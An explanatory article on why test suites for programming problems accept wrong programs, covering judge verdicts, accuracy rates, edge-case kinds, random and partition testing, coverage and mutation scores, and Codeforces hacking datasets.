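# Why test suites for programming problems miss edge cases, and how to find the missing tests automatically

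## How programs are judged by running tests

A test suite for a programming problem is a fixed set of inputs, each with an expected output or with a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. Programming-contest websites, called online judges, use test suites to grade contestants. AI researchers use them to compare language models that write code, and to decide which of a model's programs earn a reward during training. Both run each program on the inputs in the suite and accept it if every output is right.

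A problem that allows lists of up to 200,000 numbers has far more legal inputs than anyone could run, and a test suite may contain only a few dozen of them. A program can handle all of those correctly and still fail on others, often on edge cases, which are legal inputs that are at a limit of the allowed range or have an unusual shape. Building a stronger suite mostly means finding such inputs, and people increasingly do this automatically.

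### The parts of a problem

The statement of a typical contest problem might ask for the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list of n whole numbers. The input constraints define which inputs are legal, here n from 1 to 200,000 and each number from −10^9 to 10^9. A time limit, say two seconds, rules out programs that would reach the right answer too slowly. A sample test shows the format, such as the list 3, −5, 2, 4 with the answer 6, from 2 + 4. The hidden tests, which contestants do not see, determine whether a program is accepted. The problem's author gets the expected outputs for these tests by running a reference solution, a program the author believes is correct.

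Some judges store these parts as files. The *Problem Package Format*, which the online judge Kattis uses to store problems, puts the limits in a settings file and has folders for the statement, the sample data, the secret data and the accepted submissions.

Function-writing exercises have fewer parts. The two best-known collections are HumanEval, with 164 Python problems, and MBPP, with 974. Each problem has a short description of a function and tests that call the function and compare its output with the expected value. The descriptions often omit constraints. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that a description may not specify, for instance, whether the input can be negative.

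Tests also differ in how much they check. A single contest test often contains many small cases in one input file. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) reports this format in 439 of 500 problems from the judge Codeforces. Ten tests in this format may exercise a program more than a hundred single calls to a Python function would.

### Verdicts

Kattis' *How judging is done* describes the usual routine. The judge compiles the program, runs it on the first test, checks that it stayed within the limits and did not crash, and then checks the output. If the program passes, the judge restarts it on the next test. The judge stops at the first error and reports it.

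"Wrong answer" means that the program finished in time but its output was unacceptable. The ICPC, the international contest for university teams, gives this verdict even for misspelling a required word such as "impossible". "Runtime error" means that the program crashed; Codeflaws' *defect table*, which reproduces Codeforces' explanations, lists division by zero and reading outside an array among the possible causes. "Time limit exceeded" means that the program took too long on at least one test. With a limit of two seconds per test, a program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests passes, while one that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds fails, although its total is much lower.

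A rejection therefore shows only the first failure. A program with a wrong answer on test 3 may also be too slow for test 9. "Accepted" means that no test revealed a fault. Kattis' *List of possible judgements* describes an accepted program as having solved the problem "as far as we could tell".

### The two ways a suite can be wrong

A program is wrongly accepted if it passes every test but fails on some legal input, and wrongly rejected if it is correct but fails a test. Wrong rejections can happen because a test's input is illegal, such as a graph with a cycle when the problem rules out cycles. The expected output may also be wrong. For example, Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Or a test may require something that the problem statement doesn't mention.

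Two rates measure how often a suite gets it right, and *AetherCode* (2025) defines them in the standard way:

- true positive rate = correct programs accepted ÷ all correct programs
- true negative rate = wrong programs rejected ÷ all wrong programs

Suppose a problem's test suite accepts 190 of 200 correct programs and 45 of 300 wrong ones. Its true positive rate is 95%, and because it rejects the other 255 wrong programs, its true negative rate is 85%. Both rates are needed to judge a suite. An empty suite has a true positive rate of 100% because it accepts every program, and adding a test that no program can pass would raise the true negative rate to 100% but lower the true positive rate to zero.

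Adding tests can raise the true negative rate but lower the true positive rate. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) released suites of several sizes for the same problems, the smallest averaging 25 tests. According to *CodeContests-O* (2026), the larger suites raised the true negative rate to 89.35%, but the true positive rate did not stay high. Each extra test may catch a wrong program, but it may also contain an illegal input or a wrong expected output.

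Both rates assume that someone knows which programs are correct. Researchers mostly rely on the original judge's verdict, which also came from a test suite. *CodeHacker* (2026), which defines its rates this way, notes that a true positive rate well below 100% may mean that the new tests have exposed programs the judge should never have accepted. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that the Japanese judge AtCoder had accepted and identified 906 that fail on a legal input. A dataset builder who trusts the old verdicts will count a test that catches one of those programs as a bad test, and may change it even though it was right.

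Papers use conflicting names for the two errors. Wang and colleagues call a wrongly accepted program a false positive, because for them "positive" means that the suite found the program correct. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, call the same program a false negative, because they treat the suite as a bug detector, and it missed a bug. *X-Coder* (2026) applies "false-positive rate" to expected outputs rather than programs. When eight model-written solutions voted on the right output for each test, the vote was wrong 5.27% of the time.

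### Kinds of edge case

Several of the common kinds already arise in the problem of the largest run:

- Limits of the range: with n exactly 200,000, a C++ program that reserves 200,000 cells but numbers them from 1 writes past the end of its array.
- Empty or single-element input: with n = 1, a program that begins by comparing the first two numbers has no second number to read.
- Repeated values: asked for the second-smallest distinct value in [1, 1], a program that sorts the list and takes the second entry returns 1, though no such value exists.
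- All-negative values: on −3, −1, −2 the answer is −1, but a program whose best total starts at zero prints 0.
- Numeric overflow: 200,000 numbers of 10^9 add up to 2 × 10^14, while an ordinary 32-bit integer stops at about 2.1 × 10^9.
- Special graph shapes: on a tree that is one long path, a recursive search goes as deep as there are vertices and can exhaust the program's memory for nested calls.
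- Inputs that make a slow method time out: comparing every pair among 200,000 numbers takes about 20 billion comparisons.

The program that starts its best total at zero passes the sample test given earlier. It would also pass any number of random tests, as long as each test included at least one positive number.

Some edge cases depend on the method a contestant is likely to choose. *AutoCode* (2025), a system in which language models prepare contest problems, includes inputs that defeat common greedy algorithms, which always take the choice that looks best at the moment. It also includes inputs that make many values collide in a hash table, which is fast only while its entries stay spread out.

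Many of the inputs that break accepted programs do so by making them run too slowly. On Codeforces, a contestant can try to "hack" a rival's accepted program by submitting a legal input on which it fails. Among roughly a million attempts that Hort and Moonen collected, 31.4% produced a wrong answer and 9.1% a time-out. A suite made only of small inputs would miss most of the time-outs.

### Where test suites come from

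The oldest and simplest way to get tests is for a person to write them by hand. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem, but the average falls to 7.3 without four problems that each compare the program with a reference on more than a hundred random inputs. MBPP has three tests per problem. Many of HumanEval's test functions contain the comment "Check some edge cases that are easy to work out by hand". In the copy on the dataset site Hugging Face, nothing follows this comment in problem 85.

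Online judges have much more thorough suites, which experienced problem setters design to catch particular mistakes. Most judges keep these suites private. *VeriContest* (2026) reports that neither LeetCode nor Codeforces releases its hidden tests, and it had to generate replacements, about 246 per problem. The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), however, publishes its tests. Xie and colleagues ran AtCoder's official suites, although Wang and colleagues list AtCoder among the judges that do not release theirs.

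A dataset that takes its problems from a judge therefore often ships with substitute tests. Wang and colleagues compared how several collections obtained them:

| Collection | Problems | Origin of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | written by hand |
| HumanEval | 164 | written by hand |
| USACO | 307 | published by the contest |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | partly automatic, partly by experts |
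| APPS | 10,000 | copied from websites |
| CodeContests | 13,610 | small changes to existing tests |
| TACO | 26,433 | written out by a language model |
| CodeContests+ | 11,690 | programs that a language model writes |

The last four are training sets, which are too large for people to write the tests by hand, so a program "accepted" in CodeContests or TACO has passed that dataset's tests, which may not be the ones the original judge ran. These substitute tests also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues found that illegal inputs were a main cause of inaccurate verdicts in CodeContests. For their own version, they added validators, which are programs that check each input against the constraints, and checkers for problems with several right answers.

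### A wrong program that HumanEval accepts

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without duplicates. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's solution passes all the original tests and is nevertheless wrong; they exposed it with EvalPlus, their tool for adding tests to existing problems. The poster that Liu and colleagues made for the paper shows the program, whose working part is three lines long:

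```python
common_elems = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))  # the shared values, once each
common_elems.sort()                                 # now in ascending order
return list(set(common_elems))                      # into a set and out again
```

The answer is ready after the second line. The third line converts it to a set, perhaps to remove duplicates, although none remain, and Python sets have no guaranteed order. Given the lists [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

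It passes the original tests because CPython, the standard Python interpreter, stores a small set as a table of eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. In Hettinger's *set object implementation*, the source code for this part of CPython, a value's first candidate slot is its hash modulo the table size. A small positive integer is its own hash, so its slot is its remainder on division by 8. When Python turns the set back into a list, it reads the table from slot 0 upwards, so numbers from 0 to 7 come out in ascending order regardless of the order in which they were added.

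The first four rows below are HumanEval's tests, and the last is the new one:

| Shared values | Slots | Order returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 653 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 653 | right |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | right |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | right |
| none | none | empty list | right |
| 1, 6, 8 | 1, 6, 0 | 8, 1, 6 | wrong |

The first test came close to catching the error. Dividing 653 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, but slot 5 already holds the value 5. CPython then computes another slot from the old one and the remaining bits of the hash. This gives 5 × 5 + 1 + 20 = 46, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so 653 lands just after 5 and the list still looks sorted. If the test had used 656, which leaves a remainder of 0, the function would have returned [656, 1, 5] and failed.

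Python's language rules don't guarantee any of this. Replying to a Python bug report about a set that seemed to sort its elements, josh.r (2019) called the effect a quirk of small integers' hash codes and warned that other versions or interpreters could give a different order. Whether the wrong program passed therefore depended on the interpreter as well as the tests.

The number that exposes the error, 8, is already in the first list in three of HumanEval's four tests. None of those tests has 8 in the second list, so it is never a shared value and never reaches the faulty line.

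## Why suites miss the inputs on which wrong programs fail

### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a generator draws inputs at random and a wrong program fails on a share p of them. One test misses the error with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of catching the error requires (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

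| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Tests for a 95% chance of a kill | Chance that 28 tests all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5% |
| 1% | 299 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99.7% |

The last column uses 28 tests because the official suites in a dataset discussed below average about that many. Adding more tests improves detection slowly. A program that fails on 3% of inputs still passes 100 random tests about one time in twenty.

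The share p depends on the generator as well as the program. Suppose a program reads ten numbers and fails only if at least two of them are equal. Ten numbers form 45 pairs, and if the generator draws each number uniformly from 1 to 10^9, any given pair matches with probability one in a billion. About 45 in a billion inputs therefore break the program, and a 95% chance of exposing the error takes about 67 million tests, or more than 18 hours at a millisecond per test. If the generator draws from 1 to 10 instead, the inputs are still legal, but all ten numbers differ in only 10!/10^10 of cases, or 0.04%, so a single test exposes the error with probability 99.96%.

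USACO's official tests missed a similar error. In the problem *Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples*, every cow has a strategy. One program that received full marks grouped the cows by strategy and, for each group, ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. When the strategies come from a wide range, the groups stay small and the program is fast. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes how ARBITER, an AI agent that judges programs, gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy. Every game is then a tie and the right answer is zero, but the loop runs 4 × 10^10 times and the program exceeds the time limit.

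The number of tests is a poor guide to a suite's strength. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on DeepMind's system for solving contest problems, notes that a high average number of tests does not make a suite exhaustive, because some tests may examine similar cases.

### How often AtCoder's suites missed

In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) ran new tests on 541,552 solutions to 939 problems that the online judge AtCoder had accepted. They found wrongly accepted programs on 43.4% of the problems, with 3,440 bugs in total.

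The study also produced a dataset of wrong programs, described in *TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024). For each problem, the researchers wrote a generator by hand and used it to draw 100 legal inputs, picking each integer uniformly from its allowed range. They ran all the accepted programs on every input, took the most common output as correct and counted any program that disagreed as wrong. This works only if each input has a single right answer, so they set aside 48 problems that allow several. For at least 80% of the new test inputs in each programming language, more than 95% of the programs agreed on the output. The researchers checked the remaining cases by hand.

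Although 43.4% of the problems had at least one wrong program that was accepted, only about 0.6% of the accepted programs were wrong, counting one bug per program. That is an average of 3.7 wrong programs per problem. If they had been spread randomly across the problems, about 97% of the problems would have had at least one. Since far fewer did, some suites must be much weaker than others, or some problems must be much easier to get slightly wrong.

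The real number of wrong programs is probably higher, since 100 uniform inputs are a weak test. A program that fails on 0.1% of these inputs passes all 100 about 90% of the time, and the program that fails on equal values would almost always pass. The number of wrong programs found levelled off only at around 95 inputs, too close to 100 to show that more inputs would have found no others. The audit by Xie and colleagues, which used tests meant to break programs, reached 4.4%, though on a smaller set of AtCoder problems.

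A few of the 3,440 bugs were doubtful. Some C++ programs, for example, read a variable before giving it a value, so they can behave differently under another compiler setting. The team had removed some of these programs by the time of the 2024 dataset, which has 3,043 programs on 324 problems.

The official suites for these 324 problems have 28.2 tests on average, yet they missed errors that 100 or fewer uniform random inputs exposed. Many of those errors can't be very rare, because that few random inputs would usually miss an error that occurs on only 0.1% of inputs. The suites therefore missed errors partly because they had too few tests and partly because of which inputs they used.

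### Authors test the mistakes they foresee

*TrickyBugs* groups its programs by language and problem, not by kind of mistake, but it attributes many of the bugs to corner cases in the logic. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example from AtCoder in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*. The task is to check whether three numbers from 1 to 10 are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but the wrong program checks only whether they add up to 17.

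The example suite has four tests. The answer is yes for 5, 5, 7 and for 7, 5, 5, and no for 5, 7, 7 and for 5, 6, 7. Both "no" inputs are sensible near misses with one number wrong, but changing one number always changes the sum, so no test of this kind can expose the program. The input 5, 4, 8 exposes it because one number is lower by one and another is higher by one, leaving the sum unchanged.

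The problem has only 1,000 legal inputs, and the program fails on 72 of them, including 1, 6 and 10. Four random tests would have had a 26% chance of finding the error and 41 would have had a 95% chance, while someone who had thought of the sum would have needed only one test.

Problem setters try to think of such programs. In a discussion on mazihang2022's Codeforces blog, one setter describes preparing tests against plausible shortcuts as well as plainly slow solutions. The setter calls these methods "just heuristics" and adds that quite a few new setters overlook this step.

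Partition testing is more systematic. Testers divide the legal inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, such as lists with repeated values and lists without, and try at least one input from each class. This works perfectly if each class is homogeneous, meaning the program fails on all of its inputs or on none. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared this method with choosing the same number of inputs at random. They concluded that partition testing finds clearly more failures only when the classes are narrow and based on the failures the tester expects.

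A small example shows why. Suppose a program fails on 10 of 1,000 legal inputs. Ten random tests kill it with probability 9.6%. If the tester makes ten classes and draws one input from each, the chance depends on where the failing inputs lie:

| Classes and failing inputs | Chance of a kill |
|---|---|
| Ten classes of 100, with one failing input in each | 9.6% |
| Ten classes of 100, with all ten failing inputs in one class | 10% |
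| Nine classes of 10 and one of 910, with all ten failing inputs in the large class | 1.1% |
| Nine classes of 110 and one of 10 that holds exactly the failing inputs | 100% |

Dividing the inputs into classes of equal size and testing each class hardly changes the odds of finding a failure, and a bad division lowers them. A division with a class that contains only failing inputs finds a failure every time, but the tester would need to know the error to draw it. Hamlet and Taylor compare analyzing a known fault to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it lands. There is always a division that exposes all of a program's faults, but testers don't know what it is because they don't know the faults.

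The theory is still useful for designing a suite that has to reject wrong programs. Each class of inputs should target a specific suspected cause of failure, such as many values colliding in a hash table. These inputs will be atypical, which is a drawback when estimating how reliably a program works in daily use, but Hamlet and Taylor consider them appropriate for finding failures.

Boundary-value analysis applies one such suspicion, that programmers often get limits wrong by one, to every input range. The tester picks values at the ends of each range and next to them. This should catch errors like the C++ array from the first section that is one cell too short for n = 200,000, but few errors away from the limits. In the 5, 5, 7 problem the limits are 1 and 10, and the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 can form 64 ordered triples. None of them adds up to 17, so the wrong program passes every one. A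 tester who also treats 5 and 7 as boundaries and tries all 125 ordered triples of numbers from 4 to 8 finds 15 that expose the error.

### A forgotten case leaves no code to cover

Hamlet and Taylor describe "missing logic" as the most common mistake programmers make. The programmer forgets a case and so writes no code for it. These errors of omission are a problem for the usual measures of how thorough a test suite is, because those measures start from the code that exists. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, describe the most widely used ones:

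- Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs.
- Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produces. An "if" has two, true and false.
- Mutation score is the share of program mutants that the suite kills. A tool makes these mutants by copying the program and putting one small deliberate error into each copy, such as "less than" in place of "at most". A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's.

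A test suite can have full coverage or a perfect mutation score and still accept a wrong program. Among the wrongly accepted programs in *Who Judges the Judge*, 88.2% had full line coverage, 78.9% had full branch coverage and 32.5% had a perfect mutation score.

For example, the program that adds up the three numbers makes one decision, whether the sum equals 17. Any test runs all its lines, and a "yes" input and a "no" input together produce both outcomes, so the four tests give full line and branch coverage.

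To compute the mutation score, a tool might replace "equals" with each of the other five comparisons and replace 17 with 16 or 18, which makes seven mutants. The tests have sums of 19, 17, 18 and 17, and kill six of the seven. The surviving mutant outputs yes for any sum of 17 or less, and no test has a sum below 17. Adding the input 1, 1, 1 kills it and raises the mutation score to 100%. But the original wrong program correctly outputs no for 1, 1, 1, so it passes the larger suite too.

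Every mutant here changes how the program uses the sum. The program lacks a comparison of the individual numbers, and no small edit to the existing line would lead a tester to think of one. The same may be true of many real errors. *TrickyBugs* notes that a wrong program and its repaired version may differ in more than one line, because so many of the bugs come from corner cases.

Measuring branch coverage on the reference solution instead of the wrong program helps if the reference has a separate branch for the forgotten case, since full coverage then requires a test that reaches that branch. It doesn't help here, because a correct program can sort the three numbers and compare the result with 5, 5, 7, which is again a single decision.

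Mutation testing also takes the original program's behaviour as its standard. According to *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016), the original must pass every test before the analysis can begin, because otherwise the deliberate errors couldn't be told apart from real ones. A wrong program that the suite accepts also passes every test, so it meets this condition.

A score below 100% can still be useful. In the figures above, 11.8% of the wrongly accepted programs had a line that no official test ran, and 67.5% had at least one surviving mutant. Looking for an input that kills a surviving mutant might lead a tester to the real error, though in the example it led only to 1, 1, 1. Some mutants can't be killed because the change never affects the output, so even an ideal suite can't score 100% unless someone removes them from the count.

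Papers also calculate the mutation score differently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) uses both a raw score, which is the share of all mutants that the suite kills, and a normalized score, which counts only the mutants that the suite's tests reach. A suite that never runs half of a program can therefore have a perfect normalized score.

Full coverage is even weaker evidence that a suite would detect a change in the code. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that more than 20% of randomly changed programs still passed their tests, even with suites that covered every statement and branch. Some of those changes were harmless, so the figure is not a rate of missed errors. But it does show how often changes can go undetected despite full coverage, and tests chosen for coverage alone let wrong programs pass.

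### Writing and running tests costs effort and time

A test author who suspects an error may still not find an input that exposes it. Hort and Moonen describe such tests as expensive and time-consuming to create. Running them also takes machine time, and the judge has to run them again for every program it checks. With a limit of two seconds per test, 100 tests can occupy a machine for more than three minutes.

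Generating tests automatically reduces the work of creating them but doesn't eliminate it. AlphaCode's researchers made extra tests for its dataset by changing existing inputs, stopping at 200 tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. Complicated input formats kept them from reaching 200 on 6.3% of the problems. The paper also reports that, even with the extra tests, the suites for many problems accepted programs that gave right answers but were too slow.

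Careful analysis can take more time than it saves. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models a perfect systematic tester, who divides the inputs by the errors they reveal and tests exactly one from each class. The analysis takes a fixed time per input, and the paper examines how long that time must be before random testing becomes more efficient. As a rough guide, the formula at the start of this section gives 299 random tests for a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of inputs. Finding that error by analysis is hardly worthwhile if the analysis takes as long as 299 runs, but an hour of analysis is worthwhile for the error that needs 67 million random tests.

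### Statements can leave the legal inputs unclear

An author can also leave out an edge case because the problem statement doesn't specify whether it is legal. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the mean of a list, and the statement doesn't mention empty lists. Given an empty list, one plausible solution returns zero, another returns nothing and a third crashes. A test with an empty list has to favour one of these results, so it may reject programs that broke no stated rule. Without that test, the suite accepts all three programs, including any that don't do what the author intended.

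This mostly affects function-writing exercises. Ambiguous natural-language specifications also hinder automatic tools. In *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name them as a main reason conventional test generators struggle to work out the right outputs.

### Language models may make different mistakes

Problem setters have learned mostly from human contestants which mistakes to expect. If language models make different mistakes, suites written with people in mind might miss more of them. The evidence that models make different mistakes is mixed, and the evidence that suites miss more of them is weak.

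Language models sometimes write wrong programs that pass a whole test suite. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) collected 557 incorrect solutions by six models to HumanEval's problems. Nineteen of them passed every test, and the researchers found them only by checking the code by hand. But HumanEval's suites are small, so this may have little to do with the programs being written by language models.

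Hamidi and colleagues argue more directly that models err differently. They had five language models write solutions to problems from four collections, and found 73,785 wrong programs by comparing their outputs with those of reference solutions. They discarded 43,272 that almost any test would expose, then kept only the one that was hardest to expose for each task, which left 6,066. They then built small suites by drawing tests at random from a large pool until each suite matched the pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

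In 32.9% of cases, the suite chosen for line coverage included an input that made the wrong program misbehave. The figure was 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score. Only about 1–2% of the errors led to a failed test, because the expected outputs, which language models had also written, were usually wrong or too weak to reveal them.

Earlier research had found that the deliberate errors used in mutation testing resemble human mistakes closely enough to be useful substitutes for them. Hamidi and colleagues conclude from their results that these errors are not good substitutes for language models' mistakes. However, selecting the hardest error for each task lowers all three percentages, whoever wrote the programs. The tests also came from language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about suites that people wrote.

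Other studies disagree about how much models' mistakes differ from people's. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people and models introduced different kinds of defects, with models more prone to unused code and invented details. Its own dataset can't settle the question, because the researchers asked models to insert the 8,808 machine-made errors it contains. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) cites an earlier finding that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, made mistakes similar to people's on LeetCode problems.

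*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), however, found that the models' errors were tightly clustered, while human errors were more varied and harder for existing suites to catch. The paper's main concern is that suites built from the models' own errors may overlook human mistakes such as integer overflow. The idea that suites written against human mistakes are worse at catching those of language models remains a conjecture, and this finding points against it.

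## Collecting failing inputs that people have found

One way to find the tests a suite lacks is to collect inputs that people have already used to break accepted programs. Codeforces has many, because it gives contestants points for hacking each other's programs. Experts recruited for one benchmark wrote such inputs themselves.

### How hacking works on Codeforces

MikeMirzayanov, who created Codeforces, set out the default rules for hacking during a contest:

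1. Before the start, the site randomly splits the contestants into rooms of about 40.
2. When a contestant submits a program, the judge runs it on a small set of tests called pretests. If the program passes, the contestant provisionally gets points for the problem.
3. The contestant may then lock the problem. This means giving up the right to submit another program for it in return for being able to read the programs of others in the same room.
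4. A contestant who spots an error in one of these programs types in a test, or submits a generator that prints it.
5. The site checks the test against the problem's constraints. If the test is illegal, the site tells the hacker and ignores the attempt.
6. If the test is legal, the site runs the target program on it. The hacker gains 100 points if the program fails and loses 50 if it passes.

An attempt with a chance p of success gains 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. A hacker who submits an illegal input loses only time.

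The hacked contestant loses the points for the problem but can submit a corrected program, unless they have locked the problem. The site adds the hack to that contestant's pretests. After the contest, the judge runs the remaining programs on the main set of tests to decide the final results.

Hackers have to read the code closely. According to a guide by the Codeforces user qwexd, the site shows the code as an image during the contest, so they can't copy it and test it in bulk. The rules forbid text-recognition software, though hackers may retype a program and run it.

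Educational rounds and the rounds for lower-rated contestants, called Div. 3 and Div. 4, have an open hacking phase instead. For 12 hours after the contest, anyone can copy any program and try to break it, even if they haven't solved the problem. Successful hacks earn no points. Afterward, the judge reruns all the programs with the new tests included. The phase was still in use in February 2026, when chromate00 announced it for a Div. 3 round.

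Hackers can also attack programs after the results are final. MikeMirzayanov introduced "uphacking", which lets contestants from Div. 1, the top division, attack any program from almost any contest for a week. Codeforces automatically adds each successful test to the problem's suite for future submissions. A practice program that fails gets the verdict "hacked", but a program from the contest keeps its old verdict. A dataset builder who copies the contest verdicts may therefore label a program as correct even though Codeforces has a test that breaks it.

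Hacks made during a contest don't always reach the main tests in time either. In *Hack tests not added for system testing*, djm03178 (2025) reported that six successful hacks were missing from the tests when the judge decided a round's final results. The site added them about three minutes later, but only for practice submissions. djm03178 expected at least a few hundred accepted programs to fail on them.

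The site's checks can also be wrong. In one Div. 3 round, the tests for a problem included queries with x = 0, which the statement didn't allow. A commenter on I_am_Polish_Girl's blog said that the organisers removed these tests, cancelled the hacks that used x = 0 and rejudged all the programs. Other hacks reveal errors in the reference solutions. When a contestant received an unfamiliar verdict for a hack, commenters on jackylova_fan_fan_fan's blog said that the input had probably broken one of the problem setters' programs.

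### A hack from statement to failing input

In the problem *Bobritto Bandito*, from a Div. 4 round in 2025, houses stand at every integer on a line. A plague starts in house 0 and spreads each day to exactly one house next to the infected stretch. The input gives n, m, l and r, where the infected stretch runs from l to r after n days. The task is to print the ends of any stretch that could have been infected after m days.

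A correct answer must have three properties: the stretch lies between l and r, it contains m + 1 houses, and one of them is house 0. Mahfuz2411 found an accepted program that fails on this input:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Input (n, m, l, r) | 4, 1, −2, 2 |
| Right answers | −1 0 or 0 1 |
| Program's answer | −2 −1 |

The input is legal because four days of spreading produce a stretch of five houses, from −2 to 2. The program's answer has the right length and lies within that stretch, but it leaves out the house where the plague began.

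Mahfuz2411 ran the program on this input with Codeforces's own tool, posted the result, and asked how the site could have accepted the program. Mahfuz2411 later updated the post to thank another user, satyam343, for uphacking the program. Under the uphacking rules, the test became part of the problem's suite. The numbers in this input are so small that a generator for tiny cases could easily have produced it.

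### The Codehacks dataset

Hort and Moonen downloaded the hacking records for their dataset, Codehacks, through Codeforces' programming interface in November 2024. Of the site's 1,928 contests, 1,647 had hacking attempts.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Hacking attempts | 1,002,339 |
| Successful hacks | 393,382 |
| Successful hacks with a complete input, kept in the dataset | 288,617 |
| Hacked programs with source code | 2,196 |

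These counts give a success rate of 39.2%, but the paper reports 42.1%, which is the sum of its shares for wrong answers (31.4%), time-outs (9.1%) and other failures (1.6%). The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but wrong answers outnumbered time-outs by more than three to one.

Another 15.4% of the attempts had illegal inputs. Contestants who hack during a round have already written a program that passed the pretests, so they should know the input format well. The high share of illegal inputs therefore suggests that tests written by people need a validator as much as generated ones do. About half of the attempts succeeded, excluding those with illegal inputs and the few that failed for technical reasons.

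Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 successful hacks, or 27%, because the programming interface replaces part of a long input with "...". These probably included many of the hacks that caused time-outs, since those usually need long inputs. Some time-out hacks can remain, such as a single large number that makes a program loop for too long. But a suite built from Codehacks still needs tests with long inputs from another source.

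The dataset has so little source code because Codeforces asks web crawlers not to collect submissions. Hort and Moonen instead looked for the hacked programs in Code4Bench, a collection of about 3.4 million Codeforces programs from 2018. For most hacks, Codehacks users therefore have an input that broke some program but can't see the mistake or rerun the program. The input is still a useful test because other programs may contain the same mistake.

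### What hackers find and what they miss

Hacks exploit mistakes that contestants really made, and hackers often choose inputs that random testing would almost never produce. For programs that compute square roots, a commenter on qwexd's guide recommends trying inputs where the number under the root is x² or x² − 1.

Suppose a program computes the square root of a whole number, rounded down, using 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. For 10^18 − 1 the right answer is 999,999,999. Floating-point numbers of this size are 128 apart, so the program rounds the input to 10^18 and returns 10^9, which is too large by one. Fewer than one in ten million random numbers up to 10^18 would expose the error, but someone who suspects it can expose it with a single test.

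*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that random tests would miss many such errors. Its dataset contains 403 wrong programs from Codeforces, with priority given to those that had passed all the official tests before someone hacked them. A language model wrote a random generator for each problem from its statement alone. Within a minute per program, these generators found failing inputs for 58 of the 403. The dataset also includes programs that the official tests had rejected, so the result doesn't apply to hacks alone. A better generator might have found failing inputs for more programs.

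Some hacked programs contain deliberate errors. Of the 345 remaining programs, Sinha and colleagues found 21 with extra code that gave a wrong output only when the input contained a particular, unlikely number. They suggest the programmers may have planted these errors as bait for hackers. A test that targets such a number is unlikely to catch anyone else's mistake, and the uphacking rules forbid hacking programs that are wrong on purpose.

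The number of hacks also overstates the variety of mistakes. In the Codeforces problem *Array Recovery*, the input gives the first number of a list, followed by the absolute differences between neighbouring numbers. The task is to restore the list, whose numbers can't be negative, or print −1 if several lists fit. For the input 2, 6, 8, the list must begin 2, 8, because 2 − 6 is negative. The third number can be 16 or 0, so the right answer is −1. Many contestants' programs accepted the smaller candidate only if it was greater than zero, so they missed the second list. One contestant used this input to hack 14 people, but those 14 hacks add only one new test to a collection.

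Codehacks has about 52 hacks per problem on average, but they are concentrated on easier problems. Hort and Moonen suggest that Codeforces may have more easy problems, or that the less skilled contestants who solve them may write programs that are easier to break. The rules probably contribute too, because during a contest the hacker and the target must be in the same room and must both have passed the pretests for the same problem, which seldom happens when few people solve it. In a 2024 post, djm03178 calls the room system heavily dependent on luck, since a room may contain several hackable programs or none. A wrong program can also go unhacked because nobody in its room looked at it.

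The number of hacks also depends on how strong the existing tests are. Hackers can attack only programs that passed those tests, so a weaker suite leaves more easy targets. Hort and Moonen point out that Codeforces doesn't regulate how many tests a problem must have. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, describes the pretests in Div. 1 contests as typically strong. If a problem has no hacks, a suite builder can't tell from that alone whether its tests are excellent or hackers mostly ignored it.

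### Experts who write tests against known wrong programs

Experts can work on problems that hackers neglected or never saw. *AetherCode*, a benchmark, used experts for 456 problems, mostly from ICPC contests and the rest from olympiads for school students. It collected over 30,000 human-written programs, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones for each problem.

One language-model agent wrote test generators and another wrote validators. People then reviewed and corrected the validators. The resulting tests accepted all the collected correct programs and rejected 89.9% of the wrong ones.

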